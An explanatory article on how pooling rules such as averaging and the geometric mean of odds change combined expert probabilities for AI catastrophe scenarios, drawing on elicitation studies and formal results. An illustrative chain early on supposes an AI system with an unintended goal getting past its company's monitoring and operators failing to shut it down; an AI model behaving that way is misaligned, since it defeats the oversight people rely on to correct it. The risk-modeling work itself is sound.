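# How Pooling Rules Change the Combined Probability of AI Catastrophe Scenarios

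## Why AI risk models need to combine expert estimates

A risk model for an AI catastrophe describes how some great harm could come about, such as an AI-assisted attack or the loss of human control over an AI system, and assigns it a probability. When the catastrophe has never happened, that probability comes mostly from expert judgment. AI experts' answers to the same question can differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Getting a single figure from them requires a pooling rule, which is a formula that combines several experts' probabilities for an event into one. Averaging is the most familiar pooling rule, but analysts use several others, and the rules give very different results when the estimates are widely spread.

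People want a single figure because rules about risk often set limits. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want to be able to compare AI risks with limits like the one in US aviation, where the regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the limit for an AI risk were one in a thousand, a pooled answer of 2% would exceed it and a pooled answer of 0.01% would not, even if both came from the same panel.

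### Where the probabilities come from

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and waiting for the catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, makes this point and also finds the other evidence weak. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, can show that a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to how often people would use it to do harm, or how successfully. Incident databases often leave out whether AI was involved. Jackson and colleagues see the growing reliance on expert judgment as partly a way to make up for weak tests.

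Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) faced the same shortage in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they tried to derive numerical limits from expected harm. They concluded that the evidence could not support a number for biological weapons. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but used illustrative inputs they set themselves, which they would like to replace with formally collected expert estimates, incident data and better tests.

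Expert elicitation, the formal collection of expert judgments, is much older than the worry about AI. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 risk assessment of five US nuclear plants for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

An expert can put a number on a whole scenario at once. Modelers often prefer to split the scenario into a chain, a series of steps that must all happen, because narrow questions are easier to answer and the steps show where people could stop the harm. Suppose the scenario is that an AI system escapes human control and does catastrophic damage. An expert might fill in the chain like this:

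1. A company deploys an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend: 20%.
2. The system gets past the company's monitoring: 10%.
3. The operators fail to shut it down in time: 50%.
4. The damage reaches a catastrophic scale: 10%.

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The 10% in step 2 is the chance that monitoring fails if the system has an unintended goal, which may differ from the chance that it fails with an ordinary system. Since each step takes the earlier ones as given, the probability of the whole chain is the product: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. This is the chain rule of probability, as Anterola and colleagues note, and it does not require the steps to be independent. It does require experts to estimate each later probability on the condition that the earlier steps have happened,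 because otherwise the product will be wrong.

Multiplication also magnifies disagreement. If a second expert gives a third of each of these four figures, the two experts' results for the whole chain differ by a factor of 81. Some models need far more estimates. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, asks each expert for 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario in its cyber risk models, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when a scenario is split into narrow steps, experts may each imagine a different way for a step to happen, and the multiplied result may then match no coherent scenario.

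### Discussion before pooling

Experts can revise their estimates before anyone pools them. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioral methods, which combine judgments through group interaction, from mathematical ones. Pooling rules are mathematical, but the best-known structured procedures use both kinds of method, with the experts holding a discussion first and a formula combining their estimates at the end.

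The older of these is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz describe it, each expert reads the same briefing and independently writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the group agrees and disagrees and how the outliers reasoned. The experts revise their estimates and repeat the cycle until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi with 272 AI experts in late 2025. They wanted the rounds to remove artificial disagreement, which arises when people misunderstand a definition or have not thought a question through, and to leave genuine disagreement visible.

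The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first make individual estimates and discuss the results as a group. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates with a formula. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach consensus. The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the procedure on questions from natural resource management.

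Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on AI with a small panel of cybersecurity experts. They asked how likely a criminal group was to succeed at one step of an attack, producing the malicious software, with help from an AI system that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The panel started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For the easiest task, one expert first answered 75%, while the other six answered between 25% and 35%. After a five-minute discussion, that expert lowered the estimate to 30%. The disagreement was probably due to a misunderstanding, since it was resolved so quickly.

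Other gaps remain even after long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks in 2023. At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had shrunk from 250-fold to about 170-fold. Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

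The procedures still leave someone to choose a formula for combining the estimates. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes two ways to do this and reports mixed evidence on which performs better. Lorenz and Fritz, who run a Delphi with language models in place of human experts, take the mean for some quantities and the median for skewed ones. Saeri and colleagues report means, including a 21.5% probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no additional measures. Catastrophic harm here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They caution that such figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Another pooling rule could also have produced a different number from the same answers.

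### Why the estimates differ so much

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both AI development and the field where AI could do harm. They said that specialists in those fields are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development are rarer still. A panel is therefore likely to include security specialists who are guessing about AI and AI researchers who are guessing about security. Participants considered skilled general forecasters as partial substitutes, but did not settle whether forecasting skill carries over to questions as technical as how much an AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

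Experts also start from different base rates. A base rate is how often an event happens in a class of similar cases, and experts disagree about which class to use for an unprecedented event. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, the skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction look very unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, which has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans spread and large mammals disappeared from most continents. Either class can seem the natural one, and they lead to probabilities that are orders of magnitude apart. Some of the gap also comes from disagreement about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Over the next thousand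 years, the two groups gave similar probabilities of some severely bad outcome from AI, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

Experts may still disagree after seeing new test results, because they can interpret the same result in opposite ways. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, two groups of experts worked separately with identical material from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity puzzles. For the second-easiest task, the four members of one group ended with estimates between 35% and 45%, and the three members of the other ended at 27% or 28%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real attacks are messy, with many connected problems, so isolated puzzles are weak evidence about them. Discussion had brought the members of each group closer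 together, but around different answers. The panel was tiny, and a gap of less than twofold at one step is modest, but it could grow quickly along a chain of steps. Anterola and colleagues put leading AI systems at about 93% on Cybench, but higher scores have not settled the disagreement, which was over what a high score would mean.

Some experts may also be answering different questions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines an observer who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if he judges from the visible sides, 1/6 if he counts only the star he has seen, and 4/6 if he counts every side that might have one. Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance matters more than randomness for AI, and that an expert who states a "probability" may mean any of the three. Experts may define the catastrophe differently, too.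 Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures than theirs, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those figures were for an event with 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues used a threshold of one million. No pooling rule can correct for this difference, so the experts need to agree on the wording before their estimates are pooled.

### Five experts and one event

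Some pooling rules work on probabilities directly and others on odds, which express the same information differently. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p). A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111 (1 to 9). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −2.20. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and any lower probability gives negative log-odds.

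| Probability | Odds | Odds as a decimal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.001001 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.00010001 | −9.21 |
| 0.001% | 1 to 99,999 | 0.0000100001 | −11.51 |

For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, and each tenfold drop in the probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. A drop from 10% to 1% therefore changes the log-odds by about as much as a drop from 0.01% to 0.001%, even though the first is nine percentage points and the second is less than a hundredth of a point.

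Now suppose the five probabilities in the table are five experts' answers to one question about an AI catastrophe. In this invented panel, the highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest. Real panels can disagree as much. The published estimates of the twelve reviewers of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI also differ by factors of thousands or more.

Sensible pooling rules, each with serious defenders, give combined probabilities from about 2% down to a few in 100,000 or less for the same five expert estimates. A pooled figure of 2% is higher than four of the five estimates, and a figure of three in 100,000 is lower than four of the five.

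## The linear pool: averaging the probabilities

Averaging adds up the experts' probabilities and divides by the number of experts. For the five experts above, that gives (10% + 1% + 0.1% + 0.01% + 0.001%) ÷ 5, or about 2.2%. Statisticians call this rule the linear pool, and its general form lets some experts count for more than others:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that n experts give for the same event, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. A plain average gives every expert a weight of 1/n. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the formula to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace.

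### The average as a mixture

The average is exactly right when one of the five experts has the correct probability, the other four are wrong, and nobody has any idea which one is right. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the probability of the catastrophe is a fifth of 10%, plus a fifth of 1%, and so on, which comes to 2.2%. This kind of combination is called a mixture. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) interprets unequal weights in the same way, with each weight being the probability that a given expert's model is the correct one.

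Averaging can give the wrong probability, depending on how the experts' figures arose. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider two sources that give 30% and 80% for the same event. If the figures describe two equally likely cases, only one of which applies, the probability is the average, 55%. If both sources started at 50% and then saw independent evidence, the probability rises to 63%, because the evidence for the event was stronger than the evidence against it. In their simulations, which controlled how the figures arose, each rule gave the correct probability in the situation it fits.

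Experts sometimes give a probability distribution over a range of values instead of one number, and the linear pool then averages their distributions. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a framework for estimating the risk from software exploits, does this with eight experts' estimates of how well security controls work. If the experts fall into two camps, the pooled distribution can have a separate hump for each camp, so the disagreement stays visible. When each expert gives a single probability for a yes-or-no event, the pooled number hides any disagreement, since a result of 2.2% could come from the five-expert panel or from five people who all answered 2.2%.

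### Why the highest estimate controls the result

In the five-expert example, the 10% answer contributes 2 of the 2.2 percentage points in the pooled figure, or about 90%. Changes to the other answers make little difference.

| Change to the panel | Average |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.2222% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.001% to one in a billion | 2.2220% |
| All four lower answers fall to zero | 2.0% |
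| The highest answer falls from 10% to 5% | 1.2% |
| The highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | 4.2% |
| The expert who answered 10% leaves the panel | 0.28% |

With equal weights, the pooled probability cannot be higher than the highest estimate, or lower than that estimate divided by the number of experts, because no expert can contribute less than zero. If the highest estimate on a panel of five is 10%, the pooled figure will be between 2% and 10%, whatever the other four estimate.

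This floor can determine whether a risk meets a limit. If a regulator wants the probability of a catastrophe to be under 0.1%, one expert who answers 10% will keep the average from meeting that limit unless the panel has more than 100 members, even if everyone else answers zero. The outcome could depend on whether that expert agreed to join.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool. One reader objected with a lottery example, in which nine people out of ten put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1%, which would make lottery tickets a bargain. Another reader replied with an example that has the same numbers, in which ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and answer one in 100 million. The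 tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers one in ten. The person who answers one in ten is wrong about the lottery but has the only good answer about the virus, and nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the estimates.

Murray and colleagues take the median of their experts' first-round estimates, to reduce the effect of outliers before the group has discussed them. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) pooled eight experts' views on how steel moves through the US economy. They note that the linear pool has the advantage of keeping every value that any of the experts finds plausible. Under the main alternative, the logarithmic pool (a geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1), a single expert who answers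 zero makes the combined probability zero, whatever the others answer.

### Adding up the ways a catastrophe could happen

Modelers often estimate the probability of each AI catastrophe scenario separately and add up the results. Suppose one expert gives 4% for a catastrophic cyberattack and 2% for a catastrophic biological attack, another gives 0.2% and 0.6%, and at most one of the attacks can happen. Averaging each scenario gives 2.1% and 1.3%, which add up to 3.4%. The experts' totals are 6% and 0.8%, which also average 3.4%. The linear pool gives the same total whether the scenarios are added before or after pooling, a property called marginalization.

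Other rules can fail this test. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging gives every event a probability of one third. The geometric mean of odds, which averages the experts' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, gives each event 32.5%, so the total is only 97.4%. One reader suggested rescaling the probabilities to reach 100%. The author objected that the probability of A would then depend on whether someone had also asked the experts about B and C.

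Dietrich and List make a similar point about whoever chooses the questions. If the pooled probability of snow depends only on what the experts think about snow, nobody can manipulate it by adding a question about hail. A list of AI risks is open to the same kind of manipulation, since the possible catastrophes can be divided up in many ways.

A theorem makes the link between marginalization and averaging precise. It uses two conditions:

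- If all the experts give the same probabilities, the pool gives those probabilities too (unanimity).
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event (event-by-event pooling).

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, showed that when there are three or more possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both conditions. This is because if A and B cannot both happen, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their pooled probabilities, whatever figures the experts give. Weighted averages always meet this requirement, unlike geometric means.

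With only two outcomes, the pooled probabilities of the event and its opposite only have to add up to 1, and many rules meet that requirement. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer averaging for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. It becomes relevant when a modeler divides the catastrophe into kinds, because there are then more than two outcomes.

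The linear pool must also give each expert the same weight for every event. This is awkward for mixed panels, where it seems sensible to trust each specialist on their own subject. Suppose a cybersecurity specialist gives 10% for a cyber catastrophe, 10% for a biological one and 80% for neither, while a biosecurity specialist gives 2%, 6% and 92%. Using each specialist's figure for their own subject gives 10% for cyber and 6% for biology. Averaging their figures for "neither" gives 86%, so the total is 102%. Setting "neither" to 84% would fix the total, but that figure would then depend on the experts' probabilities for the two catastrophes as well as for "neither".

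Dietrich and List doubt that event-by-event pooling is always desirable. They see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should ignore what the experts think about snow and wind separately. They conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions, but not as a way to make the best use of the experts' evidence.

### Averaging and expected value

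The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that averaging leads to better decisions. Suppose you can choose between a sure payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays either 500 or nothing. One expert puts the probability of winning at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The average is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of 25.25 and makes it the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, less than the sure payoff.

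If the second expert's estimate falls to 0.0000001%, the average barely changes, and the gamble is still worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%, so the gamble would not be worth taking even if the prize were 1,000 times larger. If the second expert answers exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and no prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Ord finds this crazy. He thinks that if the prize were 500,000 and one of two experts put the probability at 10%, you should take the gamble however low the other expert's estimate was.

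His argument relies on the mixture reading. If the 10% expert is right, the original gamble is worth 50, and if the 0.1% expert is right, it is worth 0.5. With an even chance of each, it is worth 25.25. By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a catastrophic loss of 500 is worth buying if there is an even chance that the more worried expert is right.

*A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) makes the related argument that if a group pools by any other method, some bets will look fair according to its pooled probabilities even though every expert expects them to lose money. Suppose two experts agree that outcome C has a probability of 40%, but one gives 50% to A and 10% to B, and the other gives 10% to A and 50% to B. A linear pool keeps C at 40%. The logarithmic pool raises it to 47%, because disagreement lowers the geometric means for A and B, and rescaling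 then increases C's share. Somebody relying on that figure would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if C happens, although both experts would expect the buyer to lose 5 cents.

The guarantee covers only choices between two options. With three options, a linear pool can favor one that neither expert would choose. If one expert ranks B first and C last, while the other ranks C first and B last, the pool may favor A, the second choice of both. The argument also does not support equal weights over other weights. For a single yes-or-no event, any figure between the lowest and highest estimates is a linear pool with some set of weights, so a pooled answer of 0.1% for the five-expert panel would pass the test as easily as 2.2%. Ord's argument supports the higher figure, but only if the expert who answered 10% has a substantial chance of being right.

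The researcher Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, replied that Ord's example fits experts whose models exclude each other. For example, someone might make one forecast of when transformative AI will arrive by assuming it will come from today's kind of neural network, and another by assuming it will come from emulating human brains. Because these assumptions conflict, it makes sense to average the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each assumption. Sevilla thinks the geometric mean is better when each expert has considered everything, including the others' arguments, though he said he had little confidence in his reply.

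AI panels do not fit neatly into either category. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from different base rates, much like people with rival models, but after eight weeks of argument each group's final answers already allowed for some chance that the other was right.

### Information in the low estimates

Averaging can also lose information from a well-informed expert. Sevilla imagines an outsider who is unsure about an event and gives it 10%, and an insider with privileged information who gives it a very low probability. If the insider lowers their answer from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average only falls from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

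One answer is that the example only works if the modeler knows who the insider is, in which case the insider should get more weight. But to bring the average down to 0.33%, the modeler would have to give the insider about 97% of the weight.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also disputes the idea that an extreme estimate must come from better information. Suppose two experts estimate the probability that 20 coin flips will produce one particular sequence of heads and tails. An expert who knows nothing special about the coin will answer about one in a million, while one who answers 10% is claiming to know something unusual. Whether a low estimate shows special knowledge depends on what an uninformed person would have answered. That answer is in dispute for an unprecedented catastrophe, because experts disagree about the base rate.

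Ord's critics argued that well-calibrated forecasters almost never disagree by a factor of billions, so a minuscule estimate from someone willing to bet on it deserves a lot of respect. Ord replied that scientists often arrive at such estimates by building a model, calculating a probability of one in a trillion, and reporting it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

Averaging has a more general problem when experts have different evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* includes a proof that the arithmetic mean distorts the forecasters' information and is underconfident. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging but gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose two experts start with a probability of 50%, collect independent evidence against an event, and each arrive at 25%. Each piece of evidence favors "no" by 3 to 1, so together they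 favor it by 9 to 1, and the probability should be 10%. The average is still 25%, because an average can't be lower than every estimate in it.

### When the weights should change

Ord does not recommend averaging probabilities for every decision. Suppose two experts give 10% and 0.1% as the yearly probability that an institution will fail, and you want to estimate its expected lifespan. The average probability, 5.05% a year, implies about 20 years. The geometric mean of odds, at about 1%, implies about 100 years. Ord thinks it is better to calculate a lifespan from each expert's figure, which gives 10 years and 1,000 years, and then average those to get 505 years. An institution with a constant yearly risk of 0.198% has the same expected lifespan. The best single figure is therefore 5.05% for a bet on the coming year but 0.198% for the expected lifespan. Ord concludes that it is often a mistake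 to reduce the estimates to one number before knowing the decision.

The two figures differ so much because every year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert. Under Bayes' rule, each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the expert gave to what happened. The expert who answered 10% gave a 12% probability to 20 years without a failure, and the expert who answered 0.1% gave it 98%. Weights that began at 50% each should therefore be about 11% and 89% after those 20 years. The pooled yearly probability falls from 5.05% to 1.2% after 20 years and to 0.15% after 50, although neither expert has changed their mind.

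A modeler who kept the weights equal would still use 5.05%. Fixed weights are also why linear pools lack external Bayesianity, a property that the geometric mean of odds has and that the next section explains.

The same shift can make events dependent in the pool even when every expert thinks they are independent. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, take two experts who agree that two events are independent. One gives each event 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The averages are 65% and 55%, whose product is 35.75%, but the average probability that both events happen is 36.5%. The pooled probability is higher because the first event happening favors the expert who gave it 80%, and this expert also gave the second event a higher probability. The gap is small here, but it can be much larger in a long chain of steps.

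For AI catastrophes, evidence may be slow to show which experts are more accurate. A year without a catastrophe counts against an expert who expected a 10% risk every year. It hardly counts against one who expects a negligible risk now and a high one later, as AI systems improve, because a skeptic would give that year almost the same probability. The weights of this expert and the skeptic should then barely change, and the highest estimate will continue to dominate the average.

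## The geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds instead of adding their probabilities, so an expert who answers 0.001% has about as much influence on the result as one who answers 10%. To use it with n experts, convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the n-th root of the product, and convert the result back to a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

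P = O/(1 + O)

Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer, since multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, writes the rule in this form, with a weight for each expert:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

The weights add up to 1, and each is 1/n if the experts count equally. For the five-expert panel, the calculation goes like this:

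1. The log-odds of the five answers are −2.20, −4.60, −6.91, −9.21 and −11.51.
2. Their average is about −6.884.
3. The odds with that logarithm are e^(−6.884), or about 0.00102 (1 to 977).
4. The pooled probability is 0.00102/1.00102, or about 0.10%.

The linear pool gave 2.2%, about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. The gap is this large only because the estimates are so far apart. Sevilla compared the two rules on four published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war, which ran from 0.39% to 2.21%. The linear pool gives 1.10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.84%.

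The geometric mean of odds also spreads influence more evenly across the experts than the linear pool does. If any one of the five experts halves their answer, the pooled probability falls by 13% or 14%, whether the answer was 10% or 0.001%.

### Why odds and not probabilities

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would be simpler, but the result depends on whether the analyst asks for the probability that the catastrophe will happen or that it won't. For the five experts, the geometric mean of the probabilities that it will happen is 0.1%, nearly the same as the result from pooling odds. Their probabilities that it won't happen are 90%, 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999%, which have a geometric mean of 97.7%, leaving 2.3% for the catastrophe.

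The two geometric means, 0.1% and 97.7%, add up to only 97.8%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 0.102% for the catastrophe, the same probability that the geometric mean of odds gives. Pooling odds avoids the problem because reversing the question inverts each of the individual odds, which also inverts the pooled odds.

With more than two outcomes, the same procedure gives the logarithmic pool. In Neyman's weather example, one expert gives 60% to sun, 36% to cloud and 4% to rain, or odds of 15 : 9 : 1. Another gives 75%, 5% and 20%, or 15 : 1 : 4. The geometric means are 15, 3 and 2, so the pooled forecast is 75% sun, 15% cloud and 10% rain.

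### Averaging the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, someone who sees new evidence multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so an expert's log-odds are their starting log-odds plus the strength of all the evidence they have seen. Neyman points out that if the experts started from the same probability, averaging their log-odds gives the log-odds of an imaginary colleague who also started there and whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs.

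Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate this with two people who start with the same opinions about a possibly biased coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The logarithmic pool of their opinions about the bias is exactly what one person with the same starting opinions would think after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the evidence. The linear pool does worse, because it peaks near 30% and 70% and puts little probability in between, where the combined evidence points. The next section discusses extremizing, which is motivated by the question of why an analyst would average evidence when adding it seems more natural.

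In Neyman's best argument for the logarithmic pool, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, sees nothing, and gives it 0.04%, with 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert does the same with bed 2. The monster is almost certainly under bed 3. The logarithmic pool gives bed 3 94.6%, but the linear pool leaves it at 49.98% because it averages each expert's 0.04% with the other's uninformed 49.98%.

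In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), Neyman and Roughgarden connect the geometric mean of odds to calibration. Experts are calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that when one calibrated expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the first must have strong evidence, while the second's forecast is no evidence either way, so the pooled probability should be close to 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, and averaging the probabilities gives about 25%.

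This reading treats 50% as the answer of someone who knows nothing. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated this case, with a probability that starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, and experts who each report it at a random moment. Experts who look later know more and tend to give more extreme figures, so averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Alex Mennen, who wrote the post, accepted that averaging log-odds does better here for good reasons. But if an uninformed person would start at 0.1%, an expert who says 50% is better informed than one who says 0.1%, as in the coin-flip example from the last section, and the geometric mean of odds still gives 3%.

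### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose expert A gives a catastrophe a 10% probability and expert B gives it 0.1%. A test result then comes out that both consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not, so each multiplies their odds by ten. An analyst can either pool the experts' updated probabilities or update the old pooled probability.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Geometric mean of odds | Average |
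|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test result | 10% | 0.1% | 1.04% | 5.05% |
| Experts update, then analyst pools | 52.6% | 0.99% | 9.5% | 26.8% |
| Analyst pools, then updates | | | 9.5% | 34.7% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether experts update on shared evidence before or after their odds are pooled. If the evidence multiplies every expert's odds by ten, it also multiplies the geometric mean by ten. This property is called external Bayesianity, a term that Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, trace to Albert Madansky in 1964. It requires the weights to add up to 1. If they added up to 2, a tenfold change in everyone's odds would change the pooled odds a hundredfold.

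Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. One important condition, as Roche (2019) describes the theorem in *Composite Bayesian inference*, is that an outcome's pooled probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome, apart from the final rescaling.

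Roche also describes a version, designed for combining statistical models, in which an expert's weight can differ from one outcome to another. It compares every outcome with a reference outcome and stays externally Bayesian as long as the weights for each outcome add up to 1. This version suits the last section's panel of a cybersecurity specialist and a biosecurity specialist. Taking each specialist's odds of their own scenario relative to "neither" gives 10 to 80 for cyber and 6 to 92 for biology. The pooled probabilities are 10.5% for cyber, 5.5% for biology and 84% for neither, which add up to 100% without further adjustment.

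External Bayesianity is useful to a regulator, who could update last year's pooled figure without reconvening the panel. But this works only if the experts agree on how strong the new evidence is, and AI experts often don't. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, for example, the two groups interpreted the same benchmark puzzles in opposite ways.

Mennen thinks external Bayesianity is a defect in a rule that gives all experts equal weight. Suppose the test result had a 50% chance of appearing if the catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance if it was not. Expert A would have given the result a 9.5% chance, and expert B about 5%. Because A predicted it better, an analyst who began with equal trust in both should now favor A by roughly 65 to 35. With those weights, the geometric mean of odds becomes 17.8%, which no longer matches the 9.5% from updating the old pooled figure. The linear pool becomes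 34.7%, which matches the last row of the table. The linear pool is therefore externally Bayesian if the analyst keeps adjusting the weights, while the geometric mean of odds is externally Bayesian only if the analyst ignores what the evidence reveals about the experts.

Sevilla replied that he would reweight experts if he got evidence about them, but that he did not see how pooling their probabilities provided any. Mennen answered that the test result is itself that evidence. That seems right when experts use rival models, one of which is correct, though Sevilla already recommends averaging probabilities in that case. When experts have already weighed each other's arguments, a single test result is weaker evidence of who reasons better, but it still seems to be some evidence.

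### Scoring rules and the pools that go with them

The choice between the two rules also depends on how much the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, made this connection exact. A scoring rule grades a forecast after the event. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The two most common proper rules can be written as penalties:

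- The quadratic rule, or Brier score, squares the difference between 1 and the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 10% costs 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not.
- The logarithmic rule takes minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A forecast of 10% costs 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it does not.

Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and you know nothing about the subject. You could report one of their estimates at random or something in between. The table compares these choices, and lower figures are better.

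| Your forecast | Quadratic, event happens | Quadratic, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert (expected penalty) | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 30% (average) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

Under the quadratic rule, the average scores 0.04 better than a randomly chosen expert whether or not the event happens, while the geometric mean of odds, 25%, scores worse than the random expert if the event happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the geometric mean of odds scores 0.11 better than the random expert either way. The average scores 0.29 better if the event happens and 0.04 better if it does not.

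Neyman and Roughgarden proved that this holds in general. The linear pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over a random expert under the quadratic rule, and the logarithmic pool does so under the logarithmic rule. The proof depends on the pool's improvement being the same for every outcome. A forecast with a larger guaranteed improvement would therefore have to score better than the pool for every outcome. No forecast can do that under a proper rule, because someone who believed the pooled probability would then expect a better score from reporting the other forecast.

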